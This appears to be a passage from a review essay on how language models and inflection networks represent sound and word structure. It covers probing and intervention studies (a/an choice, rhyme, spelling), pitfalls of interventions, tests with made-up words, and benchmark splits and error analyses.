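*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is the most detailed intervention study on sound in language models. English uses *an* before a vowel sound, which spelling doesn't always predict, as in *an hour* and *a university*. Kim and Lee investigated whether a model that reads tokens memorises the article for each word or uses a property that words share.

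The researchers used Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, in versions with one to three billion parameters. From Wikipedia they collected words that followed *a* or *an* at least 30 times, with the same article at least 95 per cent of the time. They trained a linear classifier to predict the article from the embeddings of about 9,000 words whose first letter predicts it correctly, such as *apple* and *banana*. They then tested it on words whose first letter predicts the wrong article, where a classifier that had learned spelling would be wrong every time. It got 41 of 41 right in Llama, 49 of 50 in Gemma and 39 of 41 in Qwen, where it missed *heir* and *honors*.

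Next, they removed the classifier's direction from every embedding and trained a second classifier on the rest. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training words for testing, it scored 38 to 52 per cent, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored 57 to 61. Results this far below chance are probably a side effect of fitting the removed direction on the same words. The exceptions are a cleaner test because they were not used to fit that direction. After its removal, a non-linear classifier did no better than guessing on the exceptions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.54. The information therefore seems to lie almost entirely along one direction.

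To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee made up 500 tokens for each model by drawing random embeddings with the same average and spread as those of real words. They removed the direction from each embedding and put back a chosen amount $\alpha$. The model then had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a(n) …", with the made-up token as the noun. When $\alpha$ was set to the average for consonant words, nearly all the tokens got *a*, and when it was set to the average for vowel words, most got *an*. Only $\alpha$ had changed, and the model could not have memorised an article for a made-up token.

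This is good evidence that the article depends on a property shared by many words. It doesn't show how a word gets its value for that property, because the researchers supplied that value. A model could learn the value for *hour* separately from every other word's and still pass the test.

### Forecasting the next word

A model writes the article before the noun, so it must predict something about the noun to choose the article. Kim and Lee looked for this information in the vector the model uses to predict the article. They trained a linear map from this vector to the one the model uses a step later to predict the noun. In the late layers, the noun was among the map's top five predictions up to about 90 per cent of the time, much more often than in a control with random words in place of the article. They kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article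 and the next word, so the figure applies to fairly predictable phrases.

They had restricted the map to rotations and reflections, which are easy to reverse, so they could map the *a*/*an* direction back to the earlier position. There they replaced the vector's value along that direction with the average for the other article. At the best layer, this changed the model's choice in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

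One objection is that the edit simply makes the word *an* more likely, without involving a forecast. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested a similar objection in the Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has features for *accountant* before it writes *an*. Switching such features off made *an* less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had got the answer wrong. When they froze all other features, so that the edited ones could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore runs through intermediate steps. The interventions had almost no effect where the right answer was *a*, presumably because *a* is the default. The two smallest models always wrote *a*.

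Kim and Lee repeated the forecasting tests on a much larger Llama model, a French model and an Italian model. French uses *l'* instead of *le* or *la* before a vowel, and Italian uses *un* or *uno* depending on the sounds that follow. The table gives the best result for each test as a percentage.

| Model | Next word among top five | Same, random words | Choices changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
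| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 81.8 | 45.1 | 86.1 |
| Lucie (French) | 94.8 | 57.0 | 74.9 |
| Minerva (Italian) | 91.4 | 36.9 | 66.3 |

They also repeated the made-up-token test in both languages, and in Korean and Turkish. The Korean object particle depends on whether the noun ends in a consonant, and the Turkish locative ending depends on whether the noun's last vowel is front or back. In Korean and Turkish the noun comes first, so the model doesn't have to predict it. In all four languages, changing the token's value along the fitted direction moved the model towards the expected form. They tested only one model per language, but the languages belong to different families and the rules depend on different sounds.

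### Is it a direction for sound?

Kim and Lee also asked the three small models whether a made-up noun begins with a consonant sound or a vowel sound. Changing the noun's value along the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. They conclude that the information a model uses to choose an article is separate from the information it uses to answer questions about sound.

Another explanation is that the direction represents only whether a word follows *a* or *an*, rather than its first sound. The labels came from the article before each word in Wikipedia, not from recordings or a pronouncing dictionary. In the three small models, the same vector represents a word in the input and determines how likely the model is to write it next. To make *hour* likely after *an* and unlikely after *a*, training has to make the vectors for the two kinds of word differ. "Words that follow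 *an*" would then describe the direction as well as "words that begin with a vowel sound". Both descriptions fit the exceptions and the made-up tokens, but only the narrower one predicts that questions about sound should be unaffected. The explicit test isn't decisive either, since small models may answer such questions badly even for real words. Another task that depends on the first sound, such as alliteration, would be a better test.

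### Moving a rhyme

Rhyming requires more information about a word's sound than choosing an article does. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied how the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rhymes. They trained a linear probe to predict from a word's embedding which of 44 English sounds the word contains. The probe was about 96 per cent accurate, compared with 42 per cent for one trained on random embeddings. But random embeddings contain no information about spelling, so this comparison doesn't show whether the probe relies on sounds or letters. A test on words with misleading spellings, like Kim and Lee's, would have helped distinguish the two.

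The probe has one vector for each sound. To change a word's vowel, they subtracted the old vowel's vector $\xi$ from the embedding $E$ and added the new vowel's vector $\mu$, with a strength $c$:

$$E' = E + c\,(\mu - \xi)$$

When the model was asked for rhymes for *leet*, its suggestions changed from words with the vowel of *see* to words with the vowel of *bet* as $c$ increased. But editing *store* towards the vowel of *bet* produced words with the vowel of *see* at small values of $c$, even though that vowel was not part of the edit. The edit evidently changed more than the two vowels it was meant to swap.

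They then used copying to find where the model handles this information. They ran the model on a prompt asking for rhymes with *clean* and another asking for rhymes with *track*, and copied the output of one component at a time between the runs. Head 13 in layer 12 had the largest effect, scoring 0.48 out of 1. The next component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word to be rhymed, and its output favours tokens that sound similar, including some in other scripts, such as the Arabic letter for *sh* when the word was *plush*. They call it a "phoneme mover head". In 100 hand-checked prompts, the model never found a rhyme when the head's output was incoherent, but it also failed in 25 where the output made sense. The head's information is therefore probably necessary for rhyming but not sufficient.

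McLaughlin and colleagues also mapped the vowels by applying PCA to the head's output for 5,742 words and plotting the probe's vowel vectors on the resulting axes. Front vowels tended towards one end and back vowels towards the other, and each group was mostly ordered by how open the mouth is. The map resembles the chart phoneticians use, although a few vowels, such as the one in *bit*, were out of place. The resemblance is interesting for a model trained only on text, but the map has few vowels, and the paper gives no estimate of how often randomly labelled points would look equally orderly.

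Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked at longer poems, in which the second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the vector at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that vector with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did, even though the probes could predict the rhyme word from the same vector. The rhyme in these two models changed only when Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the last word of the first line.

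Attention weights helped find the heads responsible for the rhyme in Gemma, but they didn't show which heads were enough to change it. Copying any single head's output had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how much they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and copied the outputs of the top ones together. Copying the top three, which had weights of 0.95 to 0.99, changed almost nothing, but copying the top five switched the rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

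### Giving embeddings their letters

Researchers can also add information and train a new model with it. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, averaged each token's usual embedding with a vector built from its letters and their positions. They trained two models of about 0.9 billion parameters each, one with these embeddings and one with ordinary ones, on the same text in the same order.

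| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With letters added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

The gain in counting suggests that ordinary embeddings make letters hard to extract, which is consistent with Hiraoka and Inui's probing results. But having the letters available was not enough, since the new model still got most answers wrong. When asked to reverse *wheat*, the models wrote *wheat*. Rabe and colleagues take this as a sign that reversal needs a step-by-step procedure as well as the letters. That may be right, but a small model might also copy the word because it fails to recognise the task.

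Unlike the others, this experiment shows what a model can learn when the letters are easy to read, rather than how an existing model spells.

### Vectors the network would never produce

Editing an existing network may produce a vector unlike anything the network computes by itself. The Finnish experiment is an extreme case. An LSTM keeps every unit between −1 and 1, but multiplying a unit with a value of 0.7 by −25 gives −17.5. No Finnish noun could produce that value, which may explain the strange forms in the output.

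Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that milder edits can have the same problem. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from their average, (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the average and therefore outside the natural range. They also found that several common methods produce states that differ from natural ones in practice. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works.

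Kim and Lee found that their made-up tokens were as far from the average embedding as real words were, but much less similar to their nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. In Llama, the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour (1 for vectors pointing the same way) was 0.23 for made-up tokens and 0.68 for real words.

Changing a representation can also make it seem that a model uses information it does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this kind of "interpretability illusion". Suppose, in an invented example, that the first number in a state is 1 for front vowels and −1 for back vowels, but has no effect on the decoder's output. The second number is always 0, but changing it would change the output. A researcher takes the state (1, 0) from a word with front vowels and copies its component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, into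 the state (−1, 0) of a word with back vowels. The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second number has changed, and the researcher concludes that the decoder uses the diagonal direction to represent vowels, even though it does not use the vowel information in this state.

To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence and could become active only when an intervention pushed the model out of its normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had succeeded because of them. Two common measures of how unnatural an edited vector is were at best weakly useful for detecting these false successes. In a task about *he* and *she*, the measures were worse than guessing, because the false successes tended to lie closer to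 natural vectors than the real successes did. Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially vulnerable. In the same task, when the pathways produced unusual values in single units, 81 to 100 per cent of such a method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

Unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed almost no false successes, at most 0.8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes in a subject–verb agreement task were suspicious, but only when the search was barred from the direction that normally carries the information. The detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

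### Other components can compensate

A network may use a component even when removing it doesn't change the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual attention heads in later layers, although the repair was incomplete.

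In Llama's rhyming, for example, McLaughlin and colleagues found two more heads with nearly the same attention pattern as head 13. With all three switched off, the model could no longer write a rhyme as a single token and produced pieces instead, such as *l* and then *ush* for *plush*. It kept its original ability if any one of the three was left on. Someone who had switched the heads off one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Kadem and Zheng make the general point that a head's importance depends on which other heads are present.

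Information can also come back after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, it could still be recovered by probing later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The projection removes only information that a linear classifier can use, and later layers can apparently rebuild it from what remains.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of this compensation comes from later units following the same rule as before the removal, not from a reaction to damage. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. The head's net effect is 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, and the later unit appears to have compensated for the loss.

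One remedy is to remove the main components first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads. These ranked near the bottom in importance when the researchers removed heads one at a time from the intact model, but near the top once the three main heads were gone. The same procedure might explain why the eighth Finnish network hardly reacted to scaling. Silfverberg and colleagues suspect that it stores gradation redundantly, and scaling further units after the first five would test this.

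## Whether the features carry over to unseen words

An intervention can show that a network uses a feature in the words the researcher tried, but not that the feature also determines the network's output for words outside its training data. Linguists have a simple test for this that doesn't require access to the network's vectors.

### The made-up word test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal called a *wug*, then a picture of two, and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ...". Nobody can have memorised the plural of *wug*, so a child who answers *wugs* must be extending something learned from other words. Of the children, 91 per cent gave that answer. The same percentage gave *glasses* as the plural of *glass*, but only 36 per cent gave *tasses* as the plural of the made-up *tass*.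 Most of the others said "two tass". Many children could therefore form the plural of a familiar word but could not add the same ending to a new word that rhymed with it.

An inflection network could be in the same position. If its vectors mark some sounds as voiced and the decoder uses this to choose an ending, its output for a new word should depend on whether the word's last sound is voiced. Kim and Lee tested a similar prediction with their made-up tokens, but they set the feature's value in each vector themselves, whereas a network tested on made-up words has to infer the value from the letters.

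A wrong answer can have several causes. The encoder may fail to compute the feature for an unfamiliar string, or it may compute the feature while the decoder relies on something else, such as a memorised stem. The network may also make the right change but miscopy another part of the word. Astrach and Pinter describe the ability of inflection transformers to generalise as limited, which is consistent with their finding phonological features in them. Running the probe on the same made-up words would help to separate the possible causes.

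A network might correctly write *wugs* because *wug* looks like *bug* and *rug*, without representing voicing at all. There also isn't always one right answer. Half of Berko's twelve adults gave *bang* or *bung* as the past tense of *bing*, but only one of 86 children said *bang*. Sometimes speakers avoid giving any form. Beser, in *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021), points out that 63 Russian verbs have no first person singular in the present tense. Recurrent networks and transformers both produced one anyway.

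### Sound rules in an invented language

A stricter test is to withhold a whole sound from training, so that the model can't get the answer from a similar word. Muradoğlu and Hulden (2023), in *Do transformer models do phonology like a linguist?*, did this with an invented language of five vowels and 19 consonants. They trained a transformer to apply sound changes, with a tag marking which change to apply. For example, *moupi* with the tag for doubling a consonant becomes *mouppi*.

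They first tried 29 changes without withholding anything. Accuracy ranged from 94.8 to 100 per cent, and changes linguists consider complex, such as swapping two sounds, were not much harder than the rest. Every test word had also appeared in training with a "copy" tag, so miscopying is an unlikely cause of errors, but the words were not completely new to the network.

They then trained networks on two related changes at once. One change applied to all the relevant sounds, and the other left out one sound, which appeared only in the test.

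| Change shown in full | Change with a sound withheld | Correct on the withheld sound |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a vowel at the start of a word | Delete a vowel at the end (*u* withheld) | 98.3% |
| Shorten a vowel | Lengthen a vowel (*u* withheld) | 100% |
| Reduce a double consonant | Double a consonant (*p* withheld) | 97.4% |
| Devoice a stop at the end of a word | Voice a stop between vowels (*p* withheld) | 77.6% |
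| Devoice a stop at the start of a word | Voice a stop between vowels (*p* withheld) | 74.8% |
| Voice a stop at the start of a word | Voice a stop between vowels (*p* withheld) | 40.0% |

The vowel results are good evidence that the network treats *u* like the other vowels. But if training included no words ending in consonants, the network could pass the deletion test by always dropping the last sound.

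The results for voicing are harder to explain. In the last row, the network had been trained on *p* becoming *b*, the same change the test required, but only at the start of words. If it represented voicing as a single property of sounds, this should have helped at least as much as training on *b* becoming *p*, but accuracy was about half as high. Muradoğlu and Hulden don't explain the difference, and some of it may be chance, since they give only one result for each pair of changes. But it suggests that what the network learned about *p* and *b* was partly tied to their place in the word.

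They also tested whether a network learns something like syllables. Haplology reduces a repeated consonant–vowel pair to one, so *tatasa* becomes *tasa*. They withheld 18 such pairs from training, including *dede* and *kuku*, and the network got 94.4 per cent of the words containing them right. When the repeated pair was a vowel followed by a consonant, where the rule doesn't apply, the network was right only 78.2 per cent of the time, because it sometimes deleted the repetition anyway. Of 91 words with two places to shorten, it got one right. It shortened *fufuejaja* to *fuejaja*, for example, instead of *fueja*. Training had included no such words, so the network seems to have learned to make one deletion per word.

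Networks can therefore learn a rule that matches the linguist's on most words but differs from it on unusual ones. Elsner and Black found something similar for sound changes that depend on distant sounds. All their transformers could learn these changes, but only one tended towards a rule resembling vowel harmony rather than a rule based on counting, which is implausible for a human language. That transformer had been pretrained on artificial languages with suitable rules. A probe that detects whether a word's vowels agree couldn't show which of these rules the network applies.

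### An irregular pattern in Spanish verbs

Real languages also have patterns that neither sound nor meaning explains. In Spanish, *pongo* ("I put") has the same stem as all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*. The other present indicative forms, such as *pones*, have a different stem. Linguists call this the L-shaped pattern, after the shape that the forms sharing the stem of *pongo* make in a verb table. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues tested whether character-level transformers learn it as a pattern and extend it to new verbs.

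The researchers gave each network two forms of a verb, written in phonetic symbols, and asked for a third. Each network trained on 232 verbs, none of which appeared in the test. They varied the share of L-shaped verbs from 10 to 90 per cent and trained twelve networks for each combination of design and share. Two of the five designs gave the grammatical tags positions in the sequence, like letters, and the other three gave all tags the same position. The way the designs represented the tags' content made little difference.

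When only a tenth of the verbs were L-shaped, the standard design got 37 per cent of the forms of such verbs right, and the designs with a fixed tag position got 55 to 58 per cent. In the fixed-position designs, the pattern of right and wrong stems also divided the twelve present-tense forms into exactly the two groups a linguist would expect. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues took this as a sign that these networks had learned the L-shaped pattern as a structure, not verb by verb. But all the designs depended heavily on frequency. When 90 per cent of the training verbs were L-shaped, accuracy on the regular ones fell to between 24 and 29 per cent.

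The researchers then used 15 made-up verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 native speakers. The table shows how often people, and networks trained with 10 per cent L-shaped verbs, used the stem that the L-shaped pattern requires.

| | First person singular indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Networks, tags in sequence | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Networks, fixed tag position | 0–4% | 79–88% |

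On average, the networks chose the expected stem more often than the speakers did (43 to 49 per cent of the time, against 33), but the average alone is a poor measure of how well they had learned the pattern. Speakers extended it most readily to the form like *pongo*, and the fixed-position networks almost never did. For new verbs, these networks used one stem for the indicative and another for the subjunctive, a simpler rule than their results on real verbs suggested.

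The scores near 50 per cent may not reflect any rule. The researchers presented the two given forms in both orders, so if the forms contain one stem each, a network that always copied the stem from the form it read first would score exactly 50 per cent.

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues point out that the made-up verbs alternate between consonants in ways that don't occur in Spanish, such as *mif-* and *mip-*, so the networks may have had trouble with the sounds rather than the pattern. The unfamiliar alternations can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-position networks usually produced the expected stem in the subjunctive, where the alternations were the same. Made-up verbs with a familiar alternation, like the one in *pones* and *pongo*, would be a fairer test. The researchers also suggest checking whether the networks' vectors contain the L-shaped pattern even though the output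 doesn't follow it.

### When the test words are not really new

Ordinary accuracy scores may not show whether a network can handle new words. Researchers test on examples that the network hasn't trained on, but in inflection an example is one form of a word, and other forms of the same word may be in the training data. The plural of German *Kind* ("child") is *Kinder*, and nothing in the singular shows that the ending is *-er*. But a network that has seen *Kinder* in training only has to add *-n* to get the dative plural *Kindern*.

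Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, measured how much this helps. They re-split the 2020 shared task's data for 90 languages so that no lemma appeared in both the training and test sets. They then retrained three of the task's four best systems, along with a recurrent network of their own.

| System | Original split | No shared lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with sparse attention | 90% | 76% |
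| Transformer trained to inflect from any form | 88% | 63% |
| Standard character-level transformer | 90% | 53% |
| Recurrent network with soft attention | 85% | 39% |
| Average | 88% | 58% |

The drop was as large as 95 points for some languages with little data, but small for those with 40,000 or more training examples. Some of it is not a failure to generalise, because no learner can be expected to get a new noun's plural ending right if nothing about the noun reveals it. But at least 23 points of the standard transformer's drop were avoidable, since it matched the sparse-attention network on the original split and scored 23 points below it on the new one.

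Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, got a very different result. They tested four systems on six languages, with five random splits of each kind, and separated words with a new lemma from words with a new combination of grammatical tags. A new lemma lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average, while a new tag combination lowered it by nearly 50. They suggest the disagreement may come from how each study split its data, tag combinations that Goldman and colleagues didn't control, or the choice of systems.

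The amount of training data may matter too. The original split used by Goldman and colleagues put about 70 per cent of the examples into training, so a network had often seen most of a word's other forms. Kodner and colleagues used at most 1,600 training examples per language, plus 400 for fine-tuning, so a "known" lemma might have appeared in only one or two forms, too few to help the network much.

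The result for tags casts more doubt on claims about general features. In Turkish and Swahili, each tag corresponds roughly to one suffix, so a network that had learned what each tag does could handle new combinations. Yet with the larger training sets, new combinations lowered accuracy by 52 points in Turkish and 39 in Swahili, compared with 36 in German, where the tags combine less regularly.

These findings affect some results of the 2017 comparison more than others. According to Goldman and colleagues, all but one of the SIGMORPHON inflection tasks allowed lemmas to recur, including the one in 2016, where soft attention beat the pointer by 0.7 points. That lead is weak evidence of which network would do better on new words, because two systems with equal scores turned out to be 23 points apart. Kodner and colleagues also found that, when they controlled the overlap, scores for the same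 system varied by 12 to 13 points from one random split to another.

This problem is less likely to affect the attention maps and plots, because Aharoni and Goldberg made them with words from CELEX. Each CELEX task converts one particular form into another, so a verb is unlikely to occur twice. They don't report whether any do, and training on related verbs could still help the network with a new one. For example, training on *verflog* and *verfliege* ("evaporated" and "evaporate") exposes the network to the vowel change it needs for *flog*.

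More generally, a researcher who inspects a network because it scores highly may be inspecting one that is good at memorising words. If the decoder retrieves a memorised stem, the encoder states must contain enough information to identify the word, and a probe may then predict a feature just from the word's identity. Friedman and colleagues found with their simplified transformers that familiar examples can mislead. A simple precaution is to make every map, plot and probe twice, once for lemmas in the training data and once for new ones.

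### Reading the errors

Another simple check is to read the network's errors. In *Weird Inflects but OK*, Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) classified the errors that the two best systems from the 2017 shared task made on 1,000 test words in each of twelve languages. One system used soft attention, and the other, by Makarov and colleagues, used hard attention. The table leaves out cases where the reference answer was wrong.

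| Type of error | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Real pattern of the language, wrongly applied | 435 | 502 |
| Spelling | 55 | 71 |
| No linguistic explanation | 59 | 37 |

In about four in five of these errors, the network misapplies a real pattern, for example by using the wrong German plural ending. Many of the errors involve choices that speakers also have to memorise, so those errors aren't evidence that the network missed a rule. There were fewer bizarre errors with hard attention, but the systems also differed in their training data and output actions, so attention may not be the reason.

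Individual errors can show what kind of rule a network has learned. The soft-attention system wrote *masszázsakból* instead of *masszázsokból*, a form of the Hungarian word for "massage". Both *a* and *o* are back vowels, so the answer follows vowel harmony and is wrong only in the choice between them, which is unpredictable. The hard-attention system gave the Finnish bird name *lapinsirri* a suffix with *a* instead of *ä*. That would be correct if the name were a simple word, but it is a compound, and in Finnish only the last part of a compound affects the suffix vowel. The system seems to have applied harmony to the whole string.

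The same system changed the *t* of Finnish *kiemurtaa* ("to crawl") to *d*, where the correct form has *r*, so it weakened the consonant but produced the wrong one. We would expect this sort of error if a network represents consonant gradation as a general process, as Silfverberg and colleagues' units suggested, and selects the new consonant separately. One error is weak evidence, but researchers could count how often gradation errors take this form.

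Counting the errors by type could also test the 2017 explanation of why soft attention did better in languages with vowel harmony. If distant vowels were the reason, most of the pointer's extra errors in Turkish should be suffixes with the wrong vowel. If the extra errors were mostly dropped letters or wrong stems, the explanation would fail, even if the attention maps seemed to support it.

Examining a model's errors can also reveal faults in the data. Gorman and colleagues traced nearly a quarter of the errors they examined to wrong or incomplete reference answers. In Latin, the software that compiled the data had removed the marks for long vowels from the lemmas but left them in the inflected forms. The networks had to guess which vowels were long, and a probe for vowel length in their encoder states would often be testing for information missing from the input.
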